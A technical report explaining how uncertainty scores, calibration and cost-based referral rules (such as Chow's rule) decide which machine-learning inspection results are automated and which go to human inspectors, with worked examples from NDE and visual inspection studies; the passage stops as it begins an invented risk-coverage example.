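# Using uncertainty estimates to decide when machine-learning inspection can be automated

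## What is decided when an inspection is automated

Industrial inspection is the examination of manufactured parts, and of structures in service, for faults. In visual inspection, a person or a camera looks at an item such as a printed casing, a wafer or a strip of steel. Nondestructive evaluation (NDE) examines a part for flaws without damaging it, for example with ultrasound or X-rays. In both fields, machine-learning models can now classify items as sound or faulty, but they make mistakes, so their users must decide which results to accept and which a human inspector should check. One way is to compute an uncertainty score for each item, which is meant to be higher when the model is more likely to be wrong, and to accept the model's result without a human check only when the score is low.

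### From sensor to action

*Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis* (Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues, 2025) divides NDE into three stages: bringing the sensor to the part, collecting the data, and interpreting the data. In aerospace, robots already do most of the first two. Scanning the wing cover of a midsize civil aircraft takes about 40 minutes. An inspector then needs roughly as long to read the scan if the part is faultless, and another hour or more if something suspicious turns up. Inspectors therefore spend a good deal of time confirming that faultless parts are faultless.

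Automating the interpretation adds two steps to an inspection. A model reduces the sensor data to a score, and a rule compares the score with an operating threshold, the fixed value at which the system switches from one action to another. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (Sapoutzoglou, Ribaira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind designed for the printed casings of Philips electric shavers. Software cuts the casing out of the photograph and checks that the print is there. A detector trained only on good casings then gives each unit an anomaly score. Units below the threshold pass as defect-free. Units above it go to a classifier, which names the defect (a fingerprint, a smudge, an interrupted print) and estimates its own uncertainty, and the uncertain cases go to a person. The team has not yet tested the whole system, and it tried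 the classifier on only 24 real images. In this design, a defective casing that scores below the anomaly threshold passes without reaching the classifier, so its uncertainty is never estimated.

An automated inspection system can accept an item, reject it, or refer it to a human inspector. The automation rate, often called "coverage" in machine-learning papers, is the share of items the system decides without a human. *RobustDefect-LLM* (Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya, 2026) gives a complete rule for photographs of steel defects. Its system refers an image if the classifier gives its top answer a probability below 0.90, or if the top answer leads the runner-up by less than 0.10. (The second condition has no effect, because an answer with a probability of at least 0.90 leads by at least 0.80.) Otherwise, the system accepts the item if the severity assigned to the predicted defect is low, sends it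 for rework if medium, and rejects it if high.

On 270 test images, this rule decided 33 (12.22%) automatically and got them all right. The classifier alone was right on 268 of the 270. The rule was safe on these images but saved little work, since inspectors would have had to go through the other 237 to catch two mistakes.

### Escapes and false calls

A part can have imperfections and still be acceptable. *Guidebook for Limited Sample Probability of Detection (LS-POD) Demonstration* (Koshti, Parker and colleagues, NASA, 2021) defines a flaw as an imperfection that a test may be able to detect, and a defect as one or more flaws that fail the acceptance criteria. An automated inspection can make two kinds of error. An escape is a defective item that the system accepts automatically, and a false call is a sound item or region that it reports as defective.

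False calls soon lead to visible costs. Koshti and colleagues list extra structural analysis, repeat inspections, needless repairs, scrapped good hardware and delays. An escape has no immediate effect, and its later consequences depend on what the part does. A shaver may end up with a smudged logo, but a fan blade can fracture in flight, as one did on a United Airlines Boeing 777 flying to Hawaii in February 2018. The US accident investigator, the NTSB (2021), found that an inspector without adequate training had misjudged an indication, a signal that might come from a flaw, and that the cracked blade had gone back into service.

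A second United engine failed over Denver in 2021. According to Claims Journal's *Infrequent Inspection of Fan Blades Led to United Jet Engine Failure* (2023), software had detected two "low-level indications" in the blade at an overhaul in 2016, and an inspector attributed them to camera noise or loose grit. The NTSB said the shop should have stripped, repainted and re-inspected the blade, or passed the ambiguous indications to a team. The software had detected the indications, and the wrong decision was the inspector's. A referral rule is meant to supply what this inspection lacked, an outcome other than "accept" for doubtful evidence.

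Because a missed defect can be much worse than a false positive, designers often tolerate many false positives to avoid a few misses. In *Evaluation of AI-based Visual Crack Detection in Steel Bridges*, Kompanets, Sherry and colleagues (2026) set the threshold of their crack detector at 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. At that setting, it gave false positives in 20% of images and missed 10% of cracks. They accepted the false positives because a person can easily dismiss them, while an undetected crack can compromise the safety of the bridge.

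That reasoning depends on a person having time to dismiss false alarms. In the factory system described in *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026), the models alone would have rejected 576 of every 1,000 sound components. When the system used the plant's own acceptance criteria to interpret the models' detections, this fell to 109, and the system still caught all 104 defective components in the test. Rejecting one sound component in nine is still a lot on a line where nearly all components are sound. The test is also limited evidence that the system rarely misses defects, because a system that missed almost 3% of defective components would still catch all 104 about one time in twenty.

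### What probability of detection leaves out

NDE had a measure of detection long before it had machine learning. Probability of detection (POD) is the probability that an inspection finds a flaw, given that the flaw is there, as a function of the flaw's size. Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Estimating Probability of Detection in Structural Health Monitoring*, set out the usual model. A flaw of size *a* produces a signal

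signal = β₀ + β₁*a* + ε,

where β₀ and β₁ describe how the signal grows with size and ε is random scatter with standard deviation σ. The inspection counts a find when the signal exceeds a fixed threshold *T*, which the standards body ASTM (2021) terms the decision threshold. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, then

POD(*a*) = 1 − Φ((*T* − β₀ − β₁*a*) / σ),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution. The curve climbs from near zero for tiny flaws to near one for large ones, and it crosses 50% at the size whose average signal equals *T*. Lowering *T* raises the whole curve, and it raises the false-alarm rate too. A POD figure without a false-call figure is therefore nearly worthless. As Koshti and colleagues point out, an inspector who calls everything a flaw has a POD of 100%.

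Engineers usually summarize the curve by a₉₀, the flaw size with a POD of 90%, or by a₉₀/₉₅, an upper 95% confidence bound on that size. For fracture-critical metal parts of crewed spacecraft, NASA requires 90% POD with 95% confidence. One accepted demonstration uses at least 29 specimens with flaws of the target size, because if the true POD were only 90%, the chance of finding all 29 flaws would be 0.9²⁹, or about 4.7%.

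Probability of detection (POD) can be applied to machine learning without much trouble. Kompanets and colleagues fitted a POD curve to their detector's hits and misses on 239 photographs of bridge cracks of known length. For a 37 mm crack, the fitted curve gives a POD of 77%, while a standard industry curve for human visual inspection gives 50%. The comparison probably favors the detector, because the crack lengths came from marks that inspectors had made on the steel, so people had already found every crack in the sample.

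POD is an average over flaws of a given size, and flaws of the same size differ greatly in how easy they are to detect, so POD does not show how sure the model is about a particular item. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection* (Xia, Meeker and colleagues, 2026), five inspectors looked twice at simulated X-ray images containing 105 weld cracks, and the study estimated each crack's detection threshold, the depth at which it just becomes detectable. The typical threshold was 33.41 microns, with a standard deviation of 14.85 microns between cracks, 4.12 between inspectors and 2.09 between repeated looks. At a depth of 33 microns, the average POD is therefore about 50%, but hardly any single crack has a detection probability close to 50%. Inspectors would nearly always see a crack whose threshold is one standard deviation below average, and nearly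 always miss one whose threshold is one standard deviation above.

POD is also the wrong probability for a decision on the line. It gives the chance that a flaw of known size will produce a signal, but the system on the line has to decide whether a signal means there is a flaw at all. An uncertainty score is meant to supply that missing information for each item, but it is useful only if it rises when the model is wrong. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues warn that a model trained on few defects may confidently give a familiar label to a type of defect that was not in its training data.

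### Where referral enters the scale of automation

*Deep learning in automated ultrasonic NDE* (Cantero-Chinchilla, Wilcox and Croxford, 2021) proposed a five-level scale for how much of an inspection a machine does. At level 0, classical NDE, a person does everything, with the help of basic filters at most. At level 1, operator assistance, software may clean up the data or sharpen the images, but the operator examines all of them and makes every decision. At level 2, partial automation, the system makes some of the decisions. At level 3, operational automation, the system does all the examination and makes all the decisions, but a person designs and supervises the inspection. At level 4, full automation, the system also designs the inspection and needs no operator.

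A referral threshold first becomes useful at level 2. Below that, a person sees every item, and a score can at most help them decide where to look first. The paper's example of a level 2 decision is to accept a part if the system is "highly confident", and the threshold defines "highly" as a number. At level 3, referral becomes the exception. The system has to recognise data outside the conditions it was built for and raise a flag so that the operator can take over, whereas at level 4 there is no operator to refer to.

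In 2021 Cantero-Chinchilla and colleagues placed all the deep-learning work they reviewed at levels 1 and 2 and described level 4 as aspirational. Industry has moved more slowly than research, and in 2025 Tunukovic and colleagues found that interpretation there was still mostly manual, which they attributed partly to a lack of trust in the models. The step from level 1 to level 2 is the one that matters here because at level 2 some parts leave the building without anyone having looked at their data.

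### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a factory makes 10,000 parts, of which 1% are defective. The system automatically accepts 80% of the sound parts and 2% of the defective ones, and refers everything else.

| | Sound | Defective | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Accepted automatically | 7,920 | 2 | 7,922 |
| Referred to an inspector | 1,980 | 98 | 2,078 |
| Total | 9,900 | 100 | 10,000 |

The automation rate is 79%, so inspectors now check only about a fifth as many parts as before. Nearly 5% of the parts they check are defective, up from 1%. The 1,980 sound parts among them take up inspectors' time, but they are not false calls because nobody has yet reported them as defective.

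Two rates describe the two defective parts that got through, and they differ by a factor of about 80. The escape rate is the share of defective parts that the system accepts automatically, here 2 out of 100, or 2%. The residual defect rate is the share of automatically accepted parts that are defective, here 2 out of 7,922, or about 0.025%.

The residual defect rate nearly always sounds better than the escape rate, but a low residual rate may only mean that the production process is good. A factory that accepted all 10,000 parts without inspecting them would have a residual defect rate of 1% and an escape rate of 100%. The escape rate measures what the inspection contributes. It is also more closely related to POD. If every detected defect goes to an inspector, the escape rate is the probability of a miss, averaged over the defects the factory actually produces.

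The residual rate still matters, because it describes what the customer receives. With π for the share of parts that are defective, *e* for the escape rate and *s* for the share of sound parts that the system accepts,

residual defect rate = π*e* / (π*e* + (1 − π)*s*).

If a worn tool doubles π, the share of defective parts, the formula gives a residual defect rate roughly twice as high, even though the model, the threshold and the escape rate are unchanged. Guaranteeing the residual defect rate therefore does not guarantee the escape rate, or the reverse. A supplier who promises "99.97% good parts" has said very little about how many defects the system would catch.

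All of these figures also assume that the parts being inspected resemble those used to measure the 80% and the 2%. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a model and set its threshold and the data met in use. For example, the lamp above a conveyor may age, making every photograph a little darker than the ones used to choose the threshold. Such shifts can make a model much less accurate. Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's classifier fell from 99% accuracy on clean images to 88% when they degraded the images mildly and to below 40% when they degraded them more. A factory therefore needs to know whether it can trust a threshold set on earlier data for the parts it is inspecting now.

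## How a model's uncertainty is estimated

A model's answer can be uncertain because the data are noisy (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model has not learned enough (epistemic uncertainty). More training data of the right kind can reduce epistemic uncertainty, but aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data the model gets.

Nuclear fuel gives an example of aleatoric uncertainty. *UA-Net* (Lucke, Krajewska-Travar and colleagues, 2026) trained a network to outline the layers of coated fuel particles, each less than a millimetre across, in microscope images taken after irradiation. Irradiation can blur the line between a particle's kernel and its coating so much that even people struggle to draw it, and more training images would not make that line sharper.

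Training a network on an imperfect simulation is one source of epistemic uncertainty. Pyle (2023), in *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation*, trained networks on simulated ultrasonic images to measure cracks in pipe walls. The typical error was 0.095 mm on new simulated images and 0.63 mm on real ones. The real images had little noise, and Pyle attributes the gap to inaccuracies in the simulation. Training on real images would have helped close the gap, but more images from the same simulator could not have closed it completely.

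In *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) call the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty a convention, because the same scatter can count as either depending on the model and the features it uses. The distinction also depends on the equipment. The pipeline tool in Pyle's study moves at about 2 metres per second, so each sensor array has time for only about three ultrasonic pulses at each position. The resulting blur is irreducible for that tool, but a slower one could reduce it.

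The distinction still matters for referral because an experienced inspector may well have the knowledge the model lacks, but may do no better than the model with a blurred image unless they can take another one.

### Scores from a single prediction

The last layer of a classifier produces a number *z*ₖ, called a logit, for each class *k*. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

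*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The simplest score is the largest of these probabilities, often called the model's confidence. The margin is the gap between the largest and the second largest. Entropy, −Σ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ, takes all the classes into account. It is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Low confidence, a small margin or high entropy indicates doubt, so a system refers items with such scores.

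The three scores can disagree. Here are two invented items, with probabilities for "sound", "crack" and "scratch":

| Probabilities | Confidence | Margin | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.50, 0.48, 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.50 |

Confidence treats them alike, the margin makes the first item more doubtful, and entropy makes the second more doubtful.

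These scores take almost no extra computation, because the classifier already computes the probabilities. They reflect aleatoric uncertainty reasonably well, since the classifier tends to split the probability between classes when an image is ambiguous. They are much less dependable for epistemic uncertainty. The steel photographs that Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya used show six kinds of defect and no flawless steel, so their classifier has to assign a photograph of flawless steel to one of the six, and it may do so with high confidence. Similarly, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) shows that a network trained on handwritten digits gives some pictures of clothing very low entropy. Even when entropy is high, an inspector cannot tell from it whether the image is ambiguous or unfamiliar to the model.

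### Scores from disagreement

Epistemic uncertainty is easier to see by comparing several predictions for the same item. Different networks that fit the training data should agree if the data determine the answer, but may well differ if the data do not.

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not rely too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout leaves dropout on after training. The user runs the same image through the network perhaps 30 to 200 times, with different units off each time, and measures how much the outputs vary. Training takes no more computation than usual, but every inspection requires many passes through the network.

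A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starting points. For a measurement such as thickness, the prediction is the mean of the *m* networks' outputs *y*ᵢ, and the uncertainty score is their standard deviation:

μ = (1/*m*) Σ *y*ᵢ,  σ = √[(1/*m*) Σ (*y*ᵢ − μ)²].

Suppose five networks estimate the thickness of a pipe wall as 9.8, 10.1, 9.9, 10.3 and 9.9 mm. The mean is 10.0 mm. The squared deviations are 0.04, 0.01, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.01, which average 0.032, so σ is 0.18 mm. At another spot the networks give 8.6, 10.9, 9.4, 11.5 and 9.6 mm. The mean is again 10.0 mm, but σ is now 1.05 mm. With an operating threshold of 0.5 mm on σ, the system would accept the first estimate and refer the second.

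This σ measures only epistemic uncertainty. Each network can also estimate the noise variance for each item, which accounts for the aleatoric part. The total variance is then the average of those noise variances plus the variance of the networks' predictions. If every network estimated a noise variance of 0.01 mm² at the first spot, the total variance would be 0.042 mm², a standard deviation of 0.20 mm.

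For classifiers, mutual information makes the same separation. It is the entropy of the averaged probabilities minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Suppose two networks both give a part a 50% chance of being cracked. The averaged prediction and both individual predictions each have an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is zero. If one network instead gives 90% and the other 10%, the averaged prediction still has an entropy of 1 bit, but each individual prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. Because the entropy of the averaged prediction is the same in both cases, it can't be used alone to distinguish an ambiguous part from one on which the networks disagree.

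An ensemble of five networks needs five times as much computation and storage as a single network. Gillis and Trappenberg nevertheless describe ensembles as the usual gold standard, because networks with different starting points tend to reach different solutions, while the variants produced by dropout stay close to one solution and their predictions differ too little. Neither method detects an error that all the predictions share. If all five thickness networks had learned from a simulation that made walls look 0.5 mm too thick, the mean would be wrong by 0.5 mm and σ would not change.

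### Distance from familiar examples

Anomaly detectors measure unfamiliarity more directly. A network converts an image *x* into a list of features *f*(*x*), and in the simplest version the score is the distance to the nearest of the features *z* stored from good items:

*s*(*x*) = min ‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖.

The detector in Sapoutzoglou and colleagues' shaver inspection system uses a related idea but doesn't store examples. A small "student" network learns to reproduce the features that a "teacher" network computes for good casings. The student reproduces them poorly for anything unlike a good casing, and the size of the mismatch contributes to the anomaly score. The team trained the detector on 50 casings, and the detector takes about a quarter of a second per image.

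Distance from the stored examples can reflect epistemic uncertainty but is not designed to measure aleatoric uncertainty. It is also not a probability of error, since a sound casing under a new lamp may be far from the stored examples and a faint crack may be close to them. The usefulness of the distance depends heavily on the features. Pyle describes "feature collapse", in which a network maps an unfamiliar image to nearly the same features as a familiar one, so the distance is small when it should be large.

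### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the items it classifies with 80% confidence, it should classify 80% correctly. A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated by grouping items into bins by confidence and plotting each bin's accuracy against its average confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident model lie below it.

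Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, the average gap between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of items in each bin. Suppose a classifier's predictions on 100 images fall into two bins. In the first, which has 80 images, its average confidence is 95% and it is right on 72 (90%). In the second, which has 20, its average confidence is 70% and it is right on 12 (60%). Its ECE is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.06. The result depends on the choice of bins, especially when there are few images.

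The usual correction is temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number *T* before the softmax. Values above 1 make the probabilities more even, and values below 1 make them more extreme. With *T* = 2, for example, a prediction of 90% against 10% becomes 75% against 25%. The user picks the *T* that best fits the probabilities to a calibration set. Scaling does not change which class is most likely, so accuracy stays the same.

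Platt scaling similarly calibrates a single defect score, using a slope and an offset instead of a temperature. *Beyond CLIP* (2026) applies it to raw defect scores, fitting both parameters on labelled images that were not used to develop the detector.

For a measurement, calibration means that the predicted σ matches the size of the errors. Among items with a predicted σ of 0.2 mm, the errors should have a standard deviation of about 0.2 mm. Another check is interval coverage, the share of true values inside the predicted interval. If errors follow a normal distribution, about 95% of true values should lie within two σ of the prediction. *Multi-Task Deep Learning for Surface Metrology* (2025) checks interval coverage and whether larger predicted σ goes with larger errors. If σ is wrong by a constant factor, multiplying it by a number fitted on a calibration set corrects it.

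Ensembles can be badly calibrated despite their reputation. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) compared an ensemble of ten networks with Monte Carlo dropout, in car-crash simulation rather than inspection. The ensemble was more accurate, with an average error of 2.89% against 4.50% for dropout, but only 42.2% of true values lay within two standard deviations of its predictions. For dropout, 100% did, so its intervals were, if anything, too wide.

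### Ranking and calibration

A referral threshold works only if wrong answers tend to have more uncertain scores than right ones, and calibration does not ensure this. In the factory described earlier, with 100 defective parts in 10,000, a model that gave every part a 99% chance of being sound would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its wrong answers from its right ones because every part would have the same score.

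A badly calibrated model can still rank its wrong answers as more uncertain than its right ones. For example, if a model had 60% confidence in each right answer and 55% in each wrong one, a threshold of 58% would refer every mistake and nothing else. A common measure of this ranking is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which here is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer is scored as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one. The AUROC is 0.5 if the score is unrelated to errors and 1 if the ranking is perfect.

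With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the ranking of the items. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a general study of models that label every pixel of an image, found that it left a dropout model's ranking score at 0.722 while ECE rose from 0.035 to 0.043. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes an earlier cervical screening study in which temperature scaling cut ECE by 85 to 95% without changing how well the models distinguished the classes.

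With three or more classes, changing the temperature can change the order of items by confidence. The two invented items above both have a confidence of 0.50. At *T* = 0.5 their confidences become 0.52 and 0.67, and at *T* = 2 they become 0.46 and 0.41, so which item would be referred first depends on the temperature. There is no general reason to expect the new order to be better.

A useful threshold depends first on how well the uncertainty scores rank predictions. With enough labelled items, a factory can try different thresholds and count the errors each lets through, even if the scores can't be taken literally. Calibration becomes important when someone chooses a threshold for its literal meaning, such as "90% sure" or "within 0.5 mm".

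Düşünmez and Gümüşkaya's steel classifier was heavily underconfident. It was right on 99% of the images that the 90% confidence threshold sent to inspectors, and its ECE works out to at least 0.08. Its developers recommend resetting the threshold on representative data before production use.

### Sizing cracks in pipelines

In a thesis on ultrasonic inspection, Pyle could cite only three earlier NDE studies that had estimated the uncertainty of a deep network. Pyle's network is used with a tool that travels through an oil pipeline with the flow and scans the surrounding wall. A separate step finds the cracks, and the network estimates their depth. Underestimates are dangerous because a pipe with a deeper crack than expected may fail.

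Pyle trained the networks on 14,343 simulated sets of ultrasonic images and used 216 real sets to decide when to stop training. Pyle then tested them on 1,266 simulated and 1,269 real sets of crack images. Another 76 sets showed drilled holes, cracks buried inside the wall, and walls with no defect, none of which appeared in the training data.

The study compared an ensemble of 60 networks, an ensemble of the same size modified to prevent feature collapse, and one network run 200 times with dropout. In the modified ensemble, shortcut connections carried information about the input past some of the layers, and a limit on each network's weights (spectral normalization) stopped small changes in an image from causing large changes in the output.

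| | Ensemble | Modified ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Root-mean-square error, real cracks (mm) | 0.592 | 0.583 | 0.673 |
| Correlation of σ with error size, simulated cracks | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Correlation of σ with error size, real cracks | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.84 |

The correlations overstate how well σ predicts error. Pyle grouped cracks with similar σ and compared σ with the spread of errors in each group, so a correlation of 0.98 does not mean that σ predicts the error on an individual crack nearly perfectly. The calculation also leaves out the 10% of cracks with the highest σ, which are the ones a referral threshold would be likely to pick out.

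In that top tenth, both ensembles seriously underestimated their errors, mainly because of the 5 mm cracks. The simulation assumed that the sensors were far from the crack relative to its size, which was not true for cracks this long. All the networks had been trained on the same simulation, so they all underestimated the size of these cracks, and their disagreement did not reflect the full error. The modified ensemble still gave these cracks a higher σ, on average, than 92% of the other real cracks. That ranking was good enough for a threshold on σ to send many of them to an inspector, even though the σ values were poorly calibrated.

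All three methods gave a σ that was too small on real cracks, so Pyle concluded that reading σ as an expected error in millimetres requires real calibration data.

Dropout did poorly on the unfamiliar images, with nearly all of its σ values inside the range covering 90% of simulated cracks. The modified ensemble did best, but only 60% of the unfamiliar images had a higher σ than 90% of the real cracks (excluding 5 mm cracks). The images with the lowest σ showed a small drilled hole near the back wall, which looks much like a surface crack.

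Pyle also considered a threshold set without any real data, at the 90th percentile of σ on simulated cracks. For the modified ensemble, nearly all the unfamiliar images and nearly all the errors above 1 mm were over this threshold. For the ordinary ensemble, nearly all the real cracks were over it as well, so inspectors would have had to size almost everything themselves. The two ensembles had similar accuracy and correlations, but the threshold would have been of much use only with the modified one.

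Training all 60 networks took only about six hours on one ordinary graphics card, and the ensemble needed about 8 milliseconds per set of images. But the networks were small, and Pyle estimates that an ensemble of much larger ones could take weeks to train.

### Circuit boards, fuel particles and shavers

Later comparisons on real inspection images give less clear results. *Investigating Epistemic Uncertainty in PCB Defect Detection* (Osagie and Balasundaram, 2026) applied Monte Carlo dropout to four circuit-board inspection models. On 1,150 images of solder joints, it compared the detectors Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8, using 30 passes per image. Faster R-CNN performed far better, with an F1 score (which accounts for both missed defects and false positives) of 0.93 against 0.31. Its average entropy was also lower, as one would hope, at 0.10 against 0.27.

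Mutual information, the score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty, was instead higher for the good detector (0.0079) than for the bad one (0.0007). This may be partly because the two networks had dropout in different places and at different rates, which affects how much their outputs vary. Low mutual information can mean that a network has low epistemic uncertainty, or only that dropout barely changes its outputs. The study also reports averages over whole datasets, which do not show whether uncertainty was higher on the boards that a model got wrong.

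Lucke and colleagues trained a second network to predict where the first had mislabelled pixels in images of fuel particles. On 102 test images, it flagged 93.5% of the wrong pixels and left 91.8% of the correct ones unflagged. These are good figures, but wrong pixels are rare. If 1% of pixels were wrong, only about one flagged pixel in ten would be an actual error. The study reported an average precision, a measure of how precisely the scores pick out errors, of 0.395 out of a possible 1. In the examples shown, the uncertain areas included thin bridges between layers that the first network had missed, so the uncertainty maps could still direct an expert to real errors.

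The shaver study compared a five-network ensemble with an approximate Bayesian network, in which some of the weights vary at random from one pass to the next. Sapoutzoglou and colleagues had only 10 to 15 real training images of each defect, so they generated the rest with an image model. They tested on real photographs, eight for each of three defects. With 500 training images per defect, the results were:

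| | Ensemble | Bayesian network |
|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | 0.750 | 0.833 |
| AUROC for telling defects apart | 0.930 | 0.977 |
| ECE | 0.197 | 0.245 |
| Time per image (seconds) | 0.063 | 0.507 |

The Bayesian network was more accurate and separated the defects better, but its calibration was worse and it took eight times as long. With 100 training images per defect, its ECE had been slightly better than the ensemble's, 0.092 against 0.109. A test on 24 photographs is too small to establish any of these differences. The gap in accuracy is two images, and ECE is very rough with so few photographs.

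The uncertainty estimates were odd. In a simpler test with two defects, the Bayesian network's epistemic uncertainty was zero throughout because its passes all agreed, which the team attributes to the estimation method and the small test set. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty rose nearly sixfold as the training set grew from 50 to 500 images per defect, although more data should reduce it. The additional images were all synthetic, which may partly explain the rise.

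As with the circuit boards, the study reports average uncertainties. It therefore does not answer the most important question for referral, which is whether the four photographs the Bayesian network got wrong were also the ones with the highest uncertainty.

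## Setting a threshold from costs and tolerances

Even when a score ranks items well, someone has to choose how far down the ranking to automate decisions. That choice depends on the costs of mistakes and reviews, which can't be determined from the images.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) gives the standard answer, deriving the best possible trade-off between errors and undecided items. Researchers in this field say "reject" when a classifier gives no answer. This report calls that a referral and uses "reject" in its ordinary sense of scrapping the part.

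Let *p* be the probability that a part is defective, given its image. Let *E* be the cost of an escape, *S* the cost of scrapping a sound part and *r* the cost of a review. Accepting the part costs *pE* on average, and scrapping it costs (1 − *p*)*S*. Referring it costs *r*, if the inspector is always right. The system should take the cheapest action:

accept if *p* < *r*/*E*; reject if *p* > 1 − *r*/*S*; otherwise refer.

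Suppose a review costs 5, an escape 5,000 and a scrapped sound part 50. The system should then accept parts with *p* below 0.001, reject those above 0.9 and refer everything between. Here are the average costs for four parts:

| Defect probability | Accept | Reject | Refer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.0005 | 2.50 | 49.98 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 50.00 | 49.50 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2,500.00 | 25.00 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 4,750.00 | 2.50 | 5 |

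An escape costs 100 times as much as a scrapped sound part, so the limits are far from symmetrical, and even a part with a 99% chance of being sound should go to an inspector. Accepting and rejecting have the same expected cost, about 49.50, at *p* = *S*/(*E* + *S*), or about 0.0099. If a review cost more than 49.50, the system should refer nothing, accept parts with *p* below 0.0099 and scrap the rest.

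When every mistake has the same cost *L*, the rule becomes a single confidence limit of 1 − *r*/*L*, where *r* is the cost of a review. The system decides automatically when its confidence is above that limit. A limit of 0.90 therefore implies that a mistake costs ten times as much as a review, even if nobody considered that ratio when setting the limit.

Reviewers also miss defects. If they miss a share *m* of the defective parts they see, a referral costs *r* + *mpE*, and the accept limit becomes *r*/((1 − *m*)*E*). With *m* at 20%, the limit rises from 0.001 to 0.00125, because reviews catch fewer defects for the same cost.

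The reject limit moves much further, falling from 0.9 to (*S* − *r*)/(*S* + *mE*) = 0.043. For a part with a 5% chance of being defective, referral costs 5 for the review plus 50 for the risk that the reviewer misses a defect, a total of 55, while scrapping costs 47.50. When escapes are this expensive and reviewers can miss defects, scrapping many parts that are probably sound is cheaper than referring them.

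*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for software that reads fields from documents. The rule assumes that every reviewed item has the same probability of still being wrong after review, and adds that probability to the accept limit. If one reviewed item in 1,000 were still wrong, the limit in the example would double to 0.002. A miss rate that applies only to defective parts suits inspection better, because a sound part has no defect to miss. The paper also warns that a realistic model may need to include differences in reviewers' skill, queue delays and correlated errors.

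### Probabilities near one in a thousand

Chow's rule uses the true value of *p*, but a model supplies only an estimate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision depends only on which side of a limit the probability lies, so some errors in the estimate are harmless. If the model estimates 0.3 when the true value is 0.6, the part goes to an inspector either way.

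Small errors near the accept limit are much more expensive. Suppose the model gives 8,000 parts a defect probability of 0.0005 when the true figure is 0.005, ten times higher. The system accepts them all, and 40 defective parts escape at a cost of 200,000. Reviewing all 8,000 would have cost 40,000. Because the estimates are off by only 0.0045, they would add less than half a percentage point to the expected calibration error, and the model could still look very well calibrated on average.

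In temperature scaling, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 leaves a two-class probability of 0.5 unchanged but turns 0.001 into 0.0099. A modest change in temperature can therefore move a part's probability from the accept limit to well above it.

Checking such small probabilities requires many parts. If each part has a 0.1% chance of being defective, there is a 37% chance of finding no defects among 1,000 parts. If each has a 0.2% chance, there is still a 14% chance of finding none, so a batch of 1,000 without defects is only weak evidence for the lower rate over the higher one.

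Perfect calibration would not fully solve the problem, because calibration controls averages rather than individual probabilities, as *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains. A calibrated model might give a group of parts a probability of 0.0009 when half of them have a true probability of 0.0001 and the other half 0.0017. The system would accept the whole group, but accepting a part from the riskier half costs 8.50 on average, so those parts should have gone to an inspector.

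There are several partial remedies. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a study of medical classifiers, notes that a model can be calibrated at the threshold but wildly unreliable elsewhere. Calibration at the threshold is enough for one fixed set of costs, but if the cost of a missed defect changes, the threshold moves and the probabilities there may be unreliable. For predicted measurements, *Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) adjusts only the part of the predicted distribution at and above a chosen value. In an inspection, that value could be the crack depth at which a pipe needs repair.

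A factory can also set thresholds without taking the model's estimated probabilities literally. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when these estimates contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes a related method that chooses two limits to minimize the total cost. A factory could choose its limits this way using parts it has already inspected, but it would need enough defective parts with low scores to estimate how many the accept limit would let through.

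### The risk-coverage curve

The cost of an escape is often hard to estimate, especially when it could injure someone. A factory may find it easier to say what error rate it can tolerate or how many items its inspectors can check. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that these goals lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's. Whether the aim is to minimize cost, to automate as much as possible within a target error rate, or to minimize errors at a target automation rate, the system should decide the items with the lowest expected loss and refer the rest, with a threshold that depends on the aim.

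The risk-coverage curve shows the available choices. "Coverage" is the automation rate, and "risk" (or selective risk) is the average loss on the automated items:

selective risk = total loss on automated items / number of automated items.

If every error counts as a loss of 1, this is simply the error rate among automated decisions. To draw the curve, an engineer sorts labelled items from the least to the most uncertain, moves the threshold along the list, and plots the error rate against the automation rate. Here is an invented example with 1,000 images:

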